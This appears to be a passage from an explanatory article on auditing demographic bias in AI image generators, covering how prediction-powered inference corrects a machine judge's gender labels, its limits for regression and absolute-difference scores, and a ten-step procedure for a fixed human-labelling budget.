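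Automatic rules for dividing human labels among groups can leave the judge's errors undetected. GLIDE can assign more human labels to groups where the machine labels vary more. If each group is a prompt and the judge labels every construction worker as a man, the construction-worker prompt would receive no human labels, and the audit would not find the women the judge had mislabeled. The rule fails altogether if the groups are the judge's labels, because the machine labels within each group are identical.

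### Scores that are not averages

Besides correcting shares, PPI can estimate regression coefficients and differences between models, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). Zhu and Gligorić tested it on a regression coefficient using clips from the television series *Friends*, asking whether main characters expressed negative feelings more often than supporting ones. According to the human labels, they did, with a coefficient of 0.27. The most accurate machine labels, which came from the transcripts alone, gave a statistically significant −0.43. PPI gave 0.19, but its interval, from −1.0 to 1.5, was too wide to settle the direction.

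Bias scores based on absolute differences are harder to estimate because noise in the corrected shares still inflates them. If a balanced generator's corrected shares have a standard error of 4 points per prompt, the average score will be about 0.06 instead of 0. The auditor can avoid this by choosing in advance which occupations to compare and averaging the signed differences.

Another solution is to use sets of images as the unit instead of single images. OpenAI's measure gives each set of 20 images from one prompt a 1 if it shows more than one gender and a 0 otherwise. The measure is an average over sets, so PPI applies if people label all 20 images in each of a random sample of sets. For thirty sets, they would have to label 600 images. The same approach works for a bias score calculated on each set of 20 images, although the corrected score would still include the inflation that chance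 produces in sets of that size.

With several racial categories, ordinary PPI shares always add up to 100%, but a small share can fall below zero. If PPI++ uses a different weight for each category, the total can differ from 100%. The efficient estimator avoids both problems when the auditor uses the human sample to calculate what proportion of the people given each machine label belong to each group. Total variation distance calculated from the corrected shares will still include some noise.

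### A procedure for a fixed labelling budget

Suppose an auditor can afford human labels for 650 images and wants to compare two generators.

1. Decide what to estimate, such as the share of women among CEOs, and whether the result should describe these prompts or a wider population of prompts.
2. Generate all the images and run the judge on every one, with the same question throughout. Keep "cannot tell" as a separate label.
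3. Have people label a random pilot of 50 images, and use it to choose the judge and fix unclear instructions. Zhu and Gligorić keep such pilot labels out of the final correction, because a judge chosen for doing well on them will look better than it is.
4. Estimate the correlation between human and machine labels from the pilot. If it is below about 0.5, expect the judge to add little. If there are only a few hundred images in total, label them all.
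5. Give each generator its own 300 labels. Divide them by the judge's label, for example 100 images labelled "woman" and 200 labelled "man", and take a separate sample of the abstentions if there are any. Within each group, choose at random.
6. Split further by type of prompt only if the budget allows. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels per group for the usual intervals, so 300 labels support at most three types of prompt with two machine labels each.
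7. Have people label the images without seeing the judge's answers. For each group, multiply the proportion of women they find by the number of images in the group. Add up the results and divide by the total number of images.
8. Calculate the interval from the variation within each group and the sampling error of the machine labels. For the CEO images, 300 labels would give about ±1.9 points. If people find no women among 200 images labelled "man", don't treat the judge's miss rate as zero. Use an upper limit of about 3/200, or 1.5%.
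9. Subtract one generator's corrected share from the other's. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.
10. Publish the raw share, the share from human labels alone and the corrected share, each with its margin, along with the number of images and human labels in every group. For the human-only share, weight the groups by their size.
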